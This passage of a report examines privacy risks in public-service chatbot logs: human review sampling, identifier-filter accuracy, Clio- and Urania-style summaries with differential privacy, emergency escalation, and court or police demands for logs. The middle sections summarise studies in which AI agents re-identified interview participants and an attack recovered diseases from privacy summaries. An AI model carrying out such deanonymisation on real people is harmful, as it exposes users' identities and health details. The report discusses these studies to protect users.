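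4. Pass the sample to a small group of trained readers. At two minutes each, 100 conversations take under three and a half hours.
5. Record who opened which conversation, when and why. Someone outside the group checks this record.
6. Escalate anything dangerous to a named nurse, who can ask the manager for the phone number.
7. Delete the text after 60 days and keep the scores.

The agency should draw the sample daily because of the third step. If readers got all 3,000 conversations at the end of the month, the manager would have to keep every code until then. Otherwise, nobody could contact a woman whose conversation turned out to be alarming.

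The readers should speak the users' languages but live outside the districts they read about, since a neighbour can recognise someone's story even without a name. Their software should have no search box, so that they can't look up a relative's conversations. The access record will show whether they opened conversations that nobody assigned to them.

### How identifier filters work and fail

The simplest filters, like the one in GOV.UK Chat, look only for fixed patterns. Others use a model trained on examples to recognise names and addresses in sentences, and the most flexible give a large language model written instructions. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) compared five detectors on 1,000 invented records in 25 languages. The table shows how much of the most sensitive information they found, which includes health, religion, criminal offences and dates of birth.

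| Detector | How it works | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | Fixed patterns and a model that spots names | 7% |
| GLiNER | A small model that looks for any category the operator names | 42% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | A model trained to label eight kinds of private text | 57% |
| GPT-4.1 | A large language model with instructions | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | A large language model with instructions | 77% |

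The gap was even wider for incomplete details, such as initials or the last digits of a number. Presidio found 2% of these and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 84%. Today's strongest models would probably do better, but an agency that sends messages to an outside company for cleaning lets that company see the original text.

Suppose the invented line's filter beats all these scores and catches 95%. If 10% of the month's 200,000 conversations contain an identifier, 1,000 of those 20,000 will still contain one after filtering. The sample of 3,000 is 1.5% of the total, so readers will see about 15 of the 1,000. Without the filter, they would see about 300. Sampling does not protect the stored copy, where a thief could find all 1,000.

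This calculation treats the 95% as a share of conversations, but test results usually give the share of individual identifiers found, and a conversation can contain several. If each of the 20,000 conversations contains three identifiers, and the filter has an independent 5% chance of missing each one, at least one will remain in 14% of conversations (1 − 0.95³). That is about 2,850 conversations instead of 1,000, and readers see 43 of them instead of 15.

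A filter that catches more identifiers also tends to remove more text that isn't an identifier. For example, a blood pressure of 160/110 is dangerous in pregnancy, and if the filter deletes that reading, nobody can check the chatbot's advice. In *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, Hsu and Berlin (2026) describe a detector they built at the technology company Cisco. To compare it with other detectors, they set each one's threshold on 100,000 real chatbot conversations to keep false alarms rare, then measured how many identifiers each still found.

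They also showed how much a score depends on what counts as an identifier. They relabelled a public test set under a rule that a number needs some context to count as, say, a passport number. In five categories, 59% to 86% of the examples counted only under the original labels. An agency should therefore test a filter on messages like its own, with invented names and numbers added, before relying on a published score.

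Filters have more trouble in languages with little training data. *An Evaluation Study of Hybrid Methods for Multilingual PII Detection* (Rajgarhia, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) covered 13 such settings and found that combining fixed patterns with a language model scored 17% higher than language models alone. Vats and colleagues' comparison included 16 such languages, and the large language models did best in every language.

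A filter's average catch rate can hide poor performance in one language. Suppose 5% of the invented line's conversations are in a minority language, and the filter catches 95% of the conversations with identifiers in the main language but only 60% in the minority one. It then misses 950 conversations in the main language and 400 in the minority language, so 5% of conversations account for about 30% of the failures. If reviewers also sample minority-language conversations more heavily to check these speakers' safety, they will expose them more.

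With voice messages, software must first turn speech into text. It may write a village's name as an ordinary word, or a phone number as "oh eight, double three", which a filter that expects digits will miss. Vats and colleagues tested written text, so their rates do not apply to speech. The agency could measure its own rates by paying people to record invented messages containing names, then counting how many of those names remain after transcription and filtering.

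A recording can also identify the speaker, because a relative could recognise the voice even if identifying details have been removed from the transcript. Readers should work from transcripts, and the agency should delete the audio once someone has checked a few transcripts against it.

### Whether deleting names makes a log anonymous

HelpMum, a Nigerian health organisation, runs WhatsApp chatbots on maternal health and vaccination. Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues (2026), who all work there, used logs from both to help train two language models. They deleted the columns for user ID, phone number, name and location but kept the questions and answers. They concluded that "no re-identification was possible" but report no test of this.

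Deleting a column doesn't remove personal details that appear elsewhere in the data. If a woman writes, "I am Amina, I had my twins at the clinic behind the market", her name is still in the question. Ajibade and colleagues call the remaining text "cleaned", but they describe only removing duplicates and standardising the text, and don't mention searching it for names.

Text can identify people even when it doesn't name them. Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about how they use AI, after removing some identifying details. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) had AI agents try to identify 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, and judged that the agents got nine right. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) examined all 1,250 interviews and found what they consider verified matches for 43 (3.4%). Neither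 team had a list of the participants, so some of these matches could be wrong.

To get firmer figures, Wen and Li generated interviews based on real people whose identities they knew. They took 143 interviews in which at least one AI model could identify the person, and masked the names with standard software. At least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of them. The masking changed less than half a percent of the text and left in the ordinary descriptions of jobs, projects and dates that identified people. Replacing such details with false ones cut the average identification rate from 75% to 34%. But an agency can't do this to a log it keeps for checking advice, because the right advice depends on those details.

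Despite these results, a stranger would probably fail to identify most of HelpMum's users. Wen and Li chose people who had described themselves publicly online, and they warn against applying their rates to the general population. Most women who ask a Nigerian chatbot about a polio vaccine probably have no web page to match. HelpMum also split its logs into separate questions and answers, which makes it harder to combine facts that one woman mentioned on different days.

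But a husband, a cousin or a clinic receptionist may already know about the twins and the market, and EU regulators now ask organisations to consider who will hold the data. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft issued for consultation in July, accept that the same text can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. Under their three tests, nobody relevant should be able to isolate one person's record, link it to information about that person elsewhere, or infer something specific about them. Data are anonymous if they pass all three tests and need further analysis if they fail any.

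A detailed conversation will often fail the first test because no other user has the same combination of facts. HelpMum could fail the second if it kept the original logs, since searching them for a sentence would lead to a phone number. EU law may well not apply to HelpMum, but the tests are useful anywhere. Under the draft, a contractor that reads coded conversations for an agency covered by EU law must treat them as personal data if the agency can identify the users, even if the contractor can't.

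Ajibade and colleagues removed four kinds of identifier but did not test whether anyone could still recognise the women, and could have said so. To check, staff who already had access to the logs could have searched a few hundred questions for names and tried to trace the women with public information. HelpMum's terms of service allow research on anonymised data, so if the data were not anonymous, the terms did not cover the study. The benefit was mixed. Two HelpMum doctors rated the new maternal-health model 5% better than the model it was built from, but they rated the vaccination model 5% worse and flagged 38 critical problems in its answers, up from 13.

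### Summaries in place of transcripts

An agency can learn some things without anyone reading a conversation. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to find out what people use its Claude models for. It works in five steps:

1. A language model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted, with instructions to leave out private details.
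2. Software groups similar answers together.
3. The system discards any group with too few conversations or too few users.
4. A model writes a title and description for each remaining group, again without private details.
5. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any that still contain private information.

Analysts using Clio see a description of each group of conversations and the group's size. Clio identified the true categories of about 19,500 invented conversations with 94% accuracy, and an audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final descriptions. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, which most public services could afford.

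Clio's privacy depends on language models following instructions, which they do imperfectly. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) found that Clio-style summaries of invented medical conversations often kept the person's age, sex, symptoms or disease, and that a determined outsider could sometimes recover the disease from the final descriptions. They argue that only a mathematical guarantee would be enough. Kairouz had already helped develop a system with such a guarantee at Google.

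Anthropic, which has renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights", considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worth the effort. According to its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), privacy researchers at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users using only the published results of three studies, and failed. Annamalai and colleagues assumed a more capable attacker, so the two findings do not contradict each other.

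The Google system is Liu, Cohen and colleagues' *Urania* (2025). It groups conversations as Clio does but does not rely on a model to remove private details. In each group, a model picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. The software adds random noise to the groups' centres, sizes and keyword counts, and drops any group whose noisy size is too small. A model then writes each group's description from the most frequent keywords alone. A name that only one person mentioned should not reach the description because it should not be on the list.

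The noise provides a guarantee called differential privacy. Let *x* and *x*′ be two collections of conversations that are identical except that one contains an extra conversation, and let *M* be the whole process. For any set of possible results *E*,

Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*x*′) ∈ *E*] + δ.

If ε is 1 and δ is negligible, including a woman's conversation can make any result at most e (about 2.7) times as likely as leaving it out. Someone who reads the results therefore learns little about whether her conversation was included. A smaller ε gives more protection but needs more noise, which makes the descriptions less accurate.

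This guarantee applies to each conversation separately. Users of the invented line average four conversations a month, and for all four together the factor is e⁴, or about 55. The agency could fix this by including only one conversation per user or by adding more noise.

*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026), a Google study, used Urania to study what people ask for when they create and edit images. *SHIP* (2026) extends the method with a later system and compares that system with Urania and other methods that offer the same kind of guarantee.

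Differential privacy covers only the results the agency releases. The software still processes the original messages, and noise added to a report does not protect them if someone steals the database. The method is also designed to preserve patterns about large groups, so it does not prevent group harm. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and Clio does not support analysis by location.

Neither Clio nor Urania is suited to finding a single dangerous answer. The rule that discards small groups protects a woman who asks an unusual question, but it also hides the unusual advice she received. The pre-eclampsia fault in the invented line occurs in about 20 conversations a month. If those conversations formed their own group, a minimum group size of 50 would remove it. More likely, they would be placed in a larger group called "headaches in pregnancy", which describes them correctly but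 omits the advice to rest and wait.

Such summaries also don't reliably measure how often things go wrong. Anthropic warns that a model asked to name a problem in every conversation will find one, however small, and that two runs on the same data produce different groups. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside teams each studied about 250,000 conversations without seeing any of them. Mistakes in the categories were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations behind them. The teams had first tested their questions on public conversations, but some that worked there gave misleading results for Claude's users.

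So the invented line still needs its readers, though summaries could help staff choose test questions.

### Whether software needs the same permission as a reader

Some people would say that nobody has read a conversation if only software has processed it. They are partly right, because software does not recognise a neighbour or repeat her story to others, and the chatbot has to process her message anyway to answer it.

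However, software can analyse all 200,000 conversations while people read 3,000, and its output can affect a woman more than a stranger briefly reading her conversation would. If it labels her "at risk of violence", that label may be wrong, may be kept after the conversation is deleted, and may later be seen by someone who knows her. European data-protection law requires a legal basis for automated analysis of personal data, as it does for human review.

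The permission should depend on what the software produces and whether that can be traced to the user. If it produces only noisy totals that nobody can trace to her, the agency should explain this and let her object, but asking for individual consent would add little protection. If it attaches a label to her number or alerts a nurse, the agency should apply the same rules it applies to staff, because a person may well act on the result. If it sends her words to a new company, the agency is sharing them, even if only a machine reads them there.

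Anthropic's tool Clio conceals individuals when it is used for general research, but when Anthropic uses it to look for abuse, the company switches off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to accounts. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data*, a help page for users, explains that Clio gives employees no access to raw conversations when they study broad patterns. A user could easily take this as a promise about every use. An agency with a similar tool should explain its research and its safety investigations in the same place.

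### When a reader finds someone in danger

Sooner or later, a reader will open a conversation in which a woman says she wants to die or is bleeding heavily. An agency that invites people to write about their health and says it checks their messages has a duty to respond. A nurse may also have a professional duty to act, and some countries require staff to report child abuse.

Choi, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Collective Voice*, prepared for this on a small scale. They gave 26 women with eating disorders two chatbots, one after the other, for ten days each. Two of the researchers monitored the conversations every day and were ready to intervene if anything life-threatening appeared or a chatbot encouraged self-harm. They pseudonymised the data but kept the identifiers, so they could still identify who had written a message. The women had consented to the analysis of their chats, and the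 researchers had explained the risks and safeguards beforehand. Nothing life-threatening came up during the 20 days, so the study does not show how well the arrangement would have worked.

A public service can copy the preparation but not the daily reading. The 26 women had about 2,300 exchanges with the chatbots in total, while the invented line handles about 6,700 conversations a day, so software has to do the first reading there.

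Choi and colleagues also left ordinary misinformation uncorrected until the interviews after the trial, to see how people dealt with it. This is defensible in a short study of consenting adults who will return for an interview. A benefits line has no such interview, so if a reader finds that the chatbot wrongly told a woman she could not claim, the agency should correct the mistake before her deadline passes.

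Anonymity conflicts with rescue because a nurse who sees only a code can't call the woman it stands for. If the agency can turn the code back into a phone number to save her life, it can also do so for a worse reason, or because a court orders it to. Destroying the link between code and number prevents all of these uses, including the emergency call. Encryption and strict rules make misuse less likely, but the agency still has to choose whether to keep the link.

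The agency can reduce how often it faces the conflict by giving some help without knowing who someone is. In an emergency, the chatbot can send the fixed advice on danger signs and a number to call right away, even to women who have chosen to leave no log. For everyone else, the agency should keep the link to a woman's phone number only while a call might still help. The system could require two people to approve revealing the number, but let a nurse act alone in an emergency if she explains her decision the next morning.

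The nurse should read the message before she calls anyone, because most of the flagged messages will be harmless. What she does next depends on the danger:

| What the message suggests | What the nurse does | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A medical emergency | Calls at once and helps the woman reach a clinic | She may have no transport |
| Suicide risk | Calls at once, or passes the case to someone trained to ask about it | Involving the police could expose her to prosecution where attempted suicide is a crime |
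| Violence at home | Asks in the chat whether it is safe to talk | Her husband may be holding the phone |
| A child in danger | Follows the local reporting law, and tells the woman first if that is safe | She may stop asking for help |

If the phone is shared, the nurse should not say why she is calling until she knows who has answered. If nobody answers, she needs a rule for whether to try again, send a local health worker or stop, because a visit could put the woman in more danger than her message described.

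Users need to know about all this before they write. Some will then leave things out, and a mother who hears that staff must report child abuse may never mention abuse. That is a real drawback, but otherwise she would confide in the service without knowing that it may pass on what she says. If the law requires such reports, the spoken notice has to mention them. When a woman chooses to leave no log, the line should tell her that nobody can call her back.

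The notice already says that a nurse may read an urgent message and call. It should add: "A computer checks messages for danger, but nobody watches all the time. In an emergency, call 112." These sentences take about eight seconds and matter most at night. If the nurses start work at eight, a woman who reports heavy bleeding at midnight could wait eight hours for a call.

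## When courts, police, companies or other governments want the logs

Under the invented line's procedure, everyone who reads a conversation works for the agency or follows its instructions. Outsiders may want the same conversations for purposes no user agreed to, and some can force the agency to hand them over, which is called compelled disclosure. A user's consent doesn't protect her from this because her agreement with the agency doesn't bind a court.

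### Courts and police

For the Washington Post article *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*, Waldvogel and De Vynck (2026) searched public records and local news and found 12 court cases from the past two years that cited chatbot logs. The true number is probably higher, since police and parties to a lawsuit don't have to present everything they obtain. The cases the article describes involve commercial chatbots, but courts can generally demand a public service's records too.

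A teenager sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube, claiming that their apps had harmed his mental health. Defence lawyers put his intimate ChatGPT conversations into the court record, including one in which he had asked what his father meant by a remark about a million-dollar settlement. Messages to the invented line could also end up in court, for example if the husband of the woman hiding a benefit claim asked the court for hers during a divorce.

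The conversations often come from the person's own phone. Police in Missouri suspected a student of damaging 17 cars, and he agreed to let them search his phone. They found that he had asked ChatGPT whether anyone could know it was him. Michael Price, a lawyer at an association of criminal defence lawyers, told the Post that most people consent to such searches. Deleting the chat first may not help. Marelli warns that forensic tools can recover data that the owner of a seized phone believed she had deleted.

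Authorities also request data directly from the companies. OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier. That is a tiny share of its users, so the risk to a typical user is small, but it may be much higher for people who ask about immigration or abortion.

A demand for logs does not have to name anyone. Anti-Corruption Report's *Gen AI Chats Becoming Evidence* describes the first known US federal warrant that required OpenAI to search for particular prompts and identify the unknown person who wrote them. If police sought "everyone who asked about ending a pregnancy" from the invented line, the agency could easily find the messages with the software that scans every conversation for danger signs, then look up the phone numbers that sent them.

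American courts have not settled whether conversations with chatbots have any special protection. In February 2026, a New York judge let prosecutors use a financial executive's conversations with Claude about his legal defence, partly because Claude is not a lawyer. The same month, a Michigan judge protected the ChatGPT queries of someone representing themselves in a civil case, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Courts Grapple with Privilege Implications of AI* (2026). Both rulings were about preparing for litigation. In some countries, a nurse's notes may get more protection as medical records, but people messaging a chatbot can't count on the same protection.

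The Government Digital Service is fairly open about when it will share data from GOV.UK Chat. Its October 2025 notice says it will do so if the law requires it, "for example, by court order, or to prevent fraud or other crime". The second example is ambiguous because British data-protection law allows organisations to disclose data to help prevent crime even when nobody compels them. Someone who asks the chatbot whether she must report a week of cash work, for example, can't tell whether the Government Digital Service would disclose her conversation voluntarily.

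### Questions as public records

Governments must keep some of their records, and many must release some of them on request. The US National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, a 2026 memorandum to federal agencies about the duty to keep records, explains that using an AI system does not in itself create a federal record. An official's prompt probably becomes one if an agency system saves it and the official then circulates it or uses it for official business. A prompt that an official keeps only as a personal reminder probably doesn't.

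Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees' AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, object that agencies shield their decisions from oversight when they fail to record their use of AI. They have a point, because if a caseworker asks an AI model whether to refuse a claim, the prompt may be the best evidence of why the agency refused it.

Questions from the public are different, because they document the citizen's life more than the official's reasoning. The common uses listed in the memorandum are all staff tasks, such as drafting and summarising. But under the Federal Records Act, a record can be anything an agency receives in connection with public business and keeps, or ought to keep, as evidence of its work or for the information it contains. A citizen's question could well qualify if the agency stores it and uses it to check the chatbot.

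US federal agencies may destroy records only under a schedule that the National Archives has approved. Some schedules allow quick disposal of "transitory" records, so a short retention period may still be possible. An agency should confirm that an approved schedule allows this before it tells anyone that it deletes messages after 90 days.

An agency that must keep a record does not necessarily have to publish it. The US Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold files if releasing them would clearly be an unwarranted invasion of someone's privacy. Removing names would often not hide who wrote a conversation, so agencies should withhold whole conversations.

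Journalists can learn a lot about government AI without seeing conversation logs. For *Massachusetts' AI program is more than meets the eye* (2026), The Shoestring obtained state records showing at least 40 uses of AI in Massachusetts agencies, some of which handled medical information or social security numbers. The state released details of nine, all with the privacy impact assessment field blank. It withheld the other 31, along with technical logs. After an appeal, the state's supervisor of public records ordered the state to let the supervisor's office inspect the withheld material privately. An independent official could check a chatbot's logs in the same way, without releasing anyone's messages.

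### Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai

Crisis Text Line is an American charity whose volunteers use text messages to counsel people, many of them in severe distress. In 2018 it launched a company, Loris.ai, to sell customer-service software. The charity kept a stake in the company and shared with it data from those counselling conversations. Politico reported on the arrangement in January 2022.

The charity said it had removed identifying details, people had agreed to its terms of service, and the company's income could help pay for the helpline. Critics replied that someone thinking of suicide cannot meaningfully agree to a long legal document, and that others might still be able to identify the writer after names were removed. Some also thought it wrong for a company to profit from these conversations at all. Within days of the report, Crisis Text Line ended the sharing and asked Loris to delete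 the data.

The defence that the data were anonymous answered only one of these objections. Selling the record of a person's worst night can wrong her even if no buyer learns who she is. The Havasupai objected in a similar way to research they had not agreed to. The argument about money has more weight, because a helpline can't help anyone if it closes. But the charity could have waited until people were safe, then asked for their consent in a separate request that was easy to refuse.

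No court forced Crisis Text Line to share anything, so an agency can rule out this kind of disclosure by deciding against it and forbidding its vendors to use the data for themselves. The ban on vendors needs care, because a vendor that gives up the data can still have models trained on it. According to The Shoestring, a draft contract for Massachusetts' Medicaid programme expected vendors to refine AI models on the programme's data, then return or destroy the data when the contract ended.

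A vendor can also go bankrupt. In October 2026, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office warned in *AG Campbell Seeks Consumer Protections In Character.AI Bankruptcy* that a sale of the chatbot company's business or assets raised serious concerns about users' privacy. The invented agency could lose control of its logs the same way if a vendor held the only copy or could read what it stored. The agency would be safer if the vendor processed each message without keeping it. The Washington Post's *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic offer "zero data retention" to selected business customers.

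### What messaging companies can hand over

The messaging company has its own records of who contacted the agency. Marelli explains that many app companies keep metadata on their servers but rarely say for how long, and that authorities where the data are stored can require a company to disclose them. The agency may never learn of the demand, which can even go to a subcontractor that users don't know exists. Twilio, which provides services to some messaging companies, reported 376 requests from international agencies in the first half of 2016, up from 46 a year earlier. These figures are old, but there is little reason to think that authorities' interest has declined.

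Many countries require people to register their SIM cards, so a phone number can often be traced to a name, and a list of the numbers that messaged a helpline can amount to a list of its users. The invented line also answers questions about benefits, which gives women some cover because a message to it does not prove that someone is pregnant. A line that advised only on abortion would not give them this cover. An agency can increase the cover by using one number for many services.

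Marelli also suggests that an agency might use a popular app only to tell people about a more secure one. This would protect people who can install another app but exclude many of those who most need the service. Agencies that stay with the popular app should at least not imply that it is secure, because people may assume it is if an aid organisation uses it.

### The Rohingya registration data

In 2017, hundreds of thousands of Rohingya fled a military campaign in Myanmar to Bangladesh. UNHCR and the Bangladeshi government jointly registered them and issued the cards they needed to get aid. In June 2021, Human Rights Watch reported that Bangladesh had sent Myanmar at least 830,000 refugees' names, along with biometric and other data, so that Myanmar could decide who was eligible to return. Myanmar had agreed to take back about 42,000.

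Nearly all of the 24 refugees Human Rights Watch interviewed said that staff had told them to register for aid without mentioning that their data could go to Myanmar. One man's receipt had a tick next to a statement that he agreed to the sharing, though he said nobody had asked him. The receipt was in English, which only three of the 24 could read.

UNHCR denied wrongdoing. It said staff had asked refugees separately for permission to share data with Myanmar, and had explained that those who refused would still get aid.

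Twenty-four interviews can't establish how many of the 830,000 refugees misunderstood. But both accounts could be largely true, because UNHCR's reply is mostly about what its staff asked, while those interviewed described what they understood. A person queuing for a food card may hear two questions as one and answer yes to both. UNHCR could have checked by questioning a sample of people afterwards, and it could have asked for this permission on a day when nobody was collecting a card.

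The case also shows that remedies can do little once data has been shared. A refugee who withdrew her consent after learning that Myanmar had her data could stop UNHCR from using it, but she had no way to make Myanmar give it back.

Governments within a single country make similar demands of one another. The Shoestring reports that the US federal government demanded personal data on everyone who had received food benefits since 2020, including home addresses and immigration status, and threatened to cut funding to states that refused. Twenty-one states challenged the demand in court. Judge Maxine Chesney blocked it in 2025 because the proposed terms would have allowed the data to be shared with agencies unrelated to food benefits, potentially for immigration enforcement. She enforced her order in February 2026 after the government tried again to get the data.

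The states' success shows that an unlawful demand can be resisted. But few charities could afford such a lawsuit, and the protection lasts only as long as the courts uphold it.

### Massachusetts and America.gov

Massachusetts announced in February 2026 that it would give ChatGPT to about 40,000 executive branch staff. Residents don't use this assistant themselves, but CommonWealth Beacon's *What it means that a state AI assistant will handle your data* points out that staff work with tax records, medical histories and benefits papers, and that the assistant needs these records to be useful. If a caseworker pastes a resident's file into it, the resident may never see a notice.

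On its page *Enterprise Artificial Intelligence (AI) Assistant*, the state promises that the system runs in a "walled-off environment" and does not train public AI models. This is an improvement on staff using personal accounts. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* found that developers commonly train on those chats by default. But the state's page does not mention how long the state keeps the prompts or what happens if a court demands them. In *State says resident data is safe with state AI tool*, Smith (October 2026) reported that advocates still had concerns.

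A smaller Massachusetts project is closer to a public-service chatbot. When people call about food benefits, software transcribes the call and writes a summary, which a caseworker can edit before saving it. The department says callers hear about this before they reach a person and can opt out. It doesn't keep the full transcript, which protects callers from having every word read later. But the summary becomes part of their benefits record, where it may remain longer than a chatbot log would. The Shoestring could not establish whether the federal government might demand these summaries along with other benefits data.

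America.gov, the White House's chatbot, takes questions from the public. According to Oberoi (2026), in *The US government now has an AI chatbot*, it draws on more than 29,000 sources, has Google as a technology partner, and lets people type, speak or upload PDFs. Uploads deserve particular care. A woman who types a question about her benefit letter may reveal only the amount, but the letter probably contains her name, address and case number.

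America.gov launched with a privacy pledge. Kimery (2026), in *America.gov launches with privacy pledge as Login.gov code raises tracking questions*, reported concerns about analytics and a persistent browser identifier in Login.gov, the government's sign-in service. Such an identifier can let a website recognise the same browser on later visits. Login.gov will become more important to the chatbot. FedScoop's *Next up for America.gov?* (2026) reports that people will use Login.gov to reach services such as Medicare and passport applications through the site.

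A privacy pledge or a walled-off system does not prevent a court from demanding records the government has kept. People have to prove who they are to apply for a passport, but not to ask about the rules on overstaying a visa. If America.gov linked both to one verified account, an official could obtain a person's questions by requesting the records under that person's name. The government could avoid this by keeping general questions outside the account, even when a user has signed in for something else. Massachusetts could similarly tell staff to remove names before they use the assistant, when the task allows it.

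### The ICRC's factors for judging a demand

An organisation that receives a legal demand has to decide whether to comply, and the ICRC lists what it should consider. On the invented line, the factors would raise these questions:

- **The rule of law.** Can a judge independent of the police review the demand?
- **Human rights.** Can the woman challenge it, and would a court give her a real remedy?
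- **Conflict.** Is the authority asking for the data a party to an armed conflict or other violence?
- **What the data could reveal.** Could someone infer her religion, ethnicity or sexuality from them, and could she face persecution or the death penalty as a result? The ICRC notes that even food needs can reveal someone's religion.
- **Immunity.** Does the organisation have a legal status that makes the demand unenforceable against it?

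Many UN bodies have immunity from national courts and can refuse to hand over logs, although a government may then make their work difficult. A local charity usually has to obey a court order for them or challenge it. A government department may receive the request from a colleague in another ministry, with no court involved, and should insist on the same scrutiny as for a court order.

These questions are most useful before the line opens. If the answers are bad and the agency could not refuse a demand for the logs, it can follow the ICRC's advice for high risks and consider not collecting the data at all. An agency that waits for the first demand may have to choose between endangering its users and breaking the law.

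### Why data that nobody stored are safer

Most protections for a log work only while the agency is free to follow its own rules. If the agency can decrypt messages, a court can order it to do so. A valid order also overrides confidentiality clauses and limits on staff access. Moving the servers abroad changes which courts can demand the data, and may add a foreign court to the domestic one.

An agency cannot hand over a conversation that no longer exists. Tom's Guide's *20 million ChatGPT logs are to be shown in court* draws a comparison with services that hide people's internet traffic, the best of which keep no logs, so a court order produces nothing sensitive. In a copyright case, a court told OpenAI to turn over 20 million ChatGPT logs written by people who were not parties to the case, reportedly with identifying details removed.

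Short retention gives part of the same protection. For a user with the average four conversations a month, a demand about her phone number would reach:

| What the agency keeps | Conversations within reach |
|---|---|
| Everything for 12 months | About 48 |
| Transcripts for complaints, for 90 days | About 12 |
| Text for danger-sign checks only, for 30 days | About 4 |
| Nothing, because she said "don't save this" | 0 |

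How much a shorter retention period helps also depends on when demands arrive. If demands were equally likely to arrive at any time in the year after a conversation, an agency that kept logs for 12 months would still hold the conversation in every case. That would fall to about 25% of cases if it kept logs for 90 days, and about 8% if it kept them for 30 days. Police who are already investigating someone may act sooner, so the benefit of deleting logs earlier could be smaller.

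Deletion has to cover every copy of a conversation. *AI Can't Keep Your Secrets* (2025), a draft privacy alert from Utah, warns that caches and backups may preserve conversations after a session ends. If the invented line deleted its main log after 30 days but kept nightly backups for a year, a court could ask for the backups.

Deletion does not protect future conversations either. A court can order an organisation to stop deleting, as one ordered OpenAI to do in the copyright case in May 2025, and OpenAI could not return to its usual practice for months. If the invented line held 600,000 conversations when such an order arrived, it would hold 3 million a year later. In some countries, a court might also order it to start recording one person's messages. The no-log mode therefore protects only past conversations on the agency's own systems.

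Without logs, nobody can check conversations for errors or call a user back. Most people would probably accept logging for a question about how to fill in a form. A woman asking about an abortion where abortion is a crime has a much stronger reason to refuse it, and the agency should consider making the no-log mode the default for such subjects.

### What a notice can truthfully promise

Agencies like to reassure people, and some of the usual reassurances are false.

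| Promise | Can the agency make it? |
|---|---|
| "Your messages are confidential" | Only if it also explains the exceptions |
| "We will never share your messages" | No, because a court can order it to |
| "We will not sell your messages" | Yes, if its contracts also stop its vendors from selling them |
| "We delete your messages after 90 days" | Yes, unless a court or a records law requires it to keep them |
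| "We will tell you if someone demands your messages" | Only when the law allows it and telling her is safe |
| "If you say 'don't save this', we delete the conversation when it ends" | Yes, unless a court has ordered it to keep conversations |

The invented line could add two sentences, which take about 12 seconds to say, to its spoken notice: "The police or a court may make us hand over messages we have kept. Say 'don't save this' and we will delete the conversation when it ends." If a court stops the agency from deleting conversations, the agency should remove the second sentence at once, even if it isn't allowed to explain why.

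Mentioning the police in the notice will probably deter a few people from using the health service, as some managers will fear, and the agency should test the wording with its user panel. But the women most likely to be frightened often have the most to lose from a disclosure, and the notice's second sentence gives them a way to still get an answer. If the notice left the police out, they would be relying on confidentiality that the agency could not guarantee.

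### Handling a demand

The agency should write its procedure before it needs one:

1. Send every request to one named person, with a lawyer on call. Nobody else hands over anything, even to a police officer standing at the desk. Emergencies in which a nurse calls for help follow their own rule.
2. Check who sent the request and whether it is binding. A letter asking for cooperation is not a court order, and the agency can decline it.
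3. Stop the routine deletion of whatever the demand covers, and of nothing else. Deleting on schedule is normally lawful, but deleting evidence after a demand arrives can be an offence. In a Michigan case that Waldvogel and De Vynck describe, a judge made a salesman liable for some of his former employer's legal fees because of evidence that he had intentionally held back information.
4. Work through the ICRC's factors for the person concerned.
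5. Try to narrow the demand. Police who want to know whether a man threatened his wife on Tuesday do not need her questions about benefits since June. The agency can also ask the judge to keep the material out of the public record.
6. Challenge the demand if it is unlawful or would put someone in danger. Small agencies should find a legal charity or a partner organisation that will help before they need it.
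7. Hand over only what the final order requires, by a secure method, and record what went to whom and under which law.
8. Check what vendors hold. Their contracts should require them to pass any demand to the agency before they answer it, if the law lets them.

A request to identify everyone who asked about a subject should go to the head of the agency, because such a request makes merely asking grounds for suspicion. If the agency loses in court, it should reconsider whether it can keep storing text on that subject.

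### Telling users about a demand

The agency should normally tell the user about a demand for her logs before it complies, so that she can find a lawyer and object. Some orders forbid this, in which case the agency can ask the court to limit how long the ban lasts, and can tell her once it ends.

On the invented line, a careless message about a demand for a woman's logs could do more harm than the demand itself. If the agency texts her that "your husband's lawyer has asked for your conversations", and she shares her phone with her husband, he learns that the conversations exist. A neutral text such as "Please call us about your account" is safer, provided the line occasionally sends similar messages to everyone. The person who takes her call should check that she is alone before explaining. A woman who cannot read should get an equally neutral voice message instead.

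Everyone else should learn how often the agency receives demands for logs. Each year it can publish how many it received, how many it refused, how many people were affected and what kinds of authority asked. If there were only one or two demands, it should give a range such as "fewer than five". It can play the same figures on the phone line when it repeats the notice, so that people who can't read the report can use them to decide what to ask.
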